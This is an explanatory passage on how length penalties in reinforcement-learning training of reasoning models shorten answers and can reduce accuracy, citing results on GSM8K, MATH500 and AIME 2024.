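Raising the length penalty eventually removes tokens that the model needs to answer correctly. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports training a one-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a penalty of 0.005 per token. On GSM8K, its answers shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The training still worked as designed, because the reward, accuracy minus the penalty, rose from 0.15 to 0.21. The 49 tokens removed had each added about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, less than the 0.5 points that the penalty subtracted for each one.

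If the penalty for length is too harsh, accuracy can collapse even when wrong answers earn no reward. In one experiment in *ExpThink* (2026), correct answers that were too long earned nothing, just like wrong ones. The model learned to write very short answers, and its accuracy fell to 7.9% on AIME 2024 and 43.6% on MATH500.

The same restriction can also remove waste from easy problems and useful reasoning from hard ones. On questions that the model answered correctly on every attempt, Wu and colleagues cut off any answer more than three standard deviations longer than average. The shortened answer usually lost its conclusion and therefore its reward. They combined this with an overall limit on length during training. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter model's average answer on MATH500 fell from 3,557 tokens to 861, and accuracy went from 94.3% to 94.5%. On AIME 2024,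 its average answer fell from 10,299 tokens to 2,622, and accuracy fell from 72.4% to 65.3%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, its AIME answers averaged 4,151 tokens and its accuracy was 73.2%.
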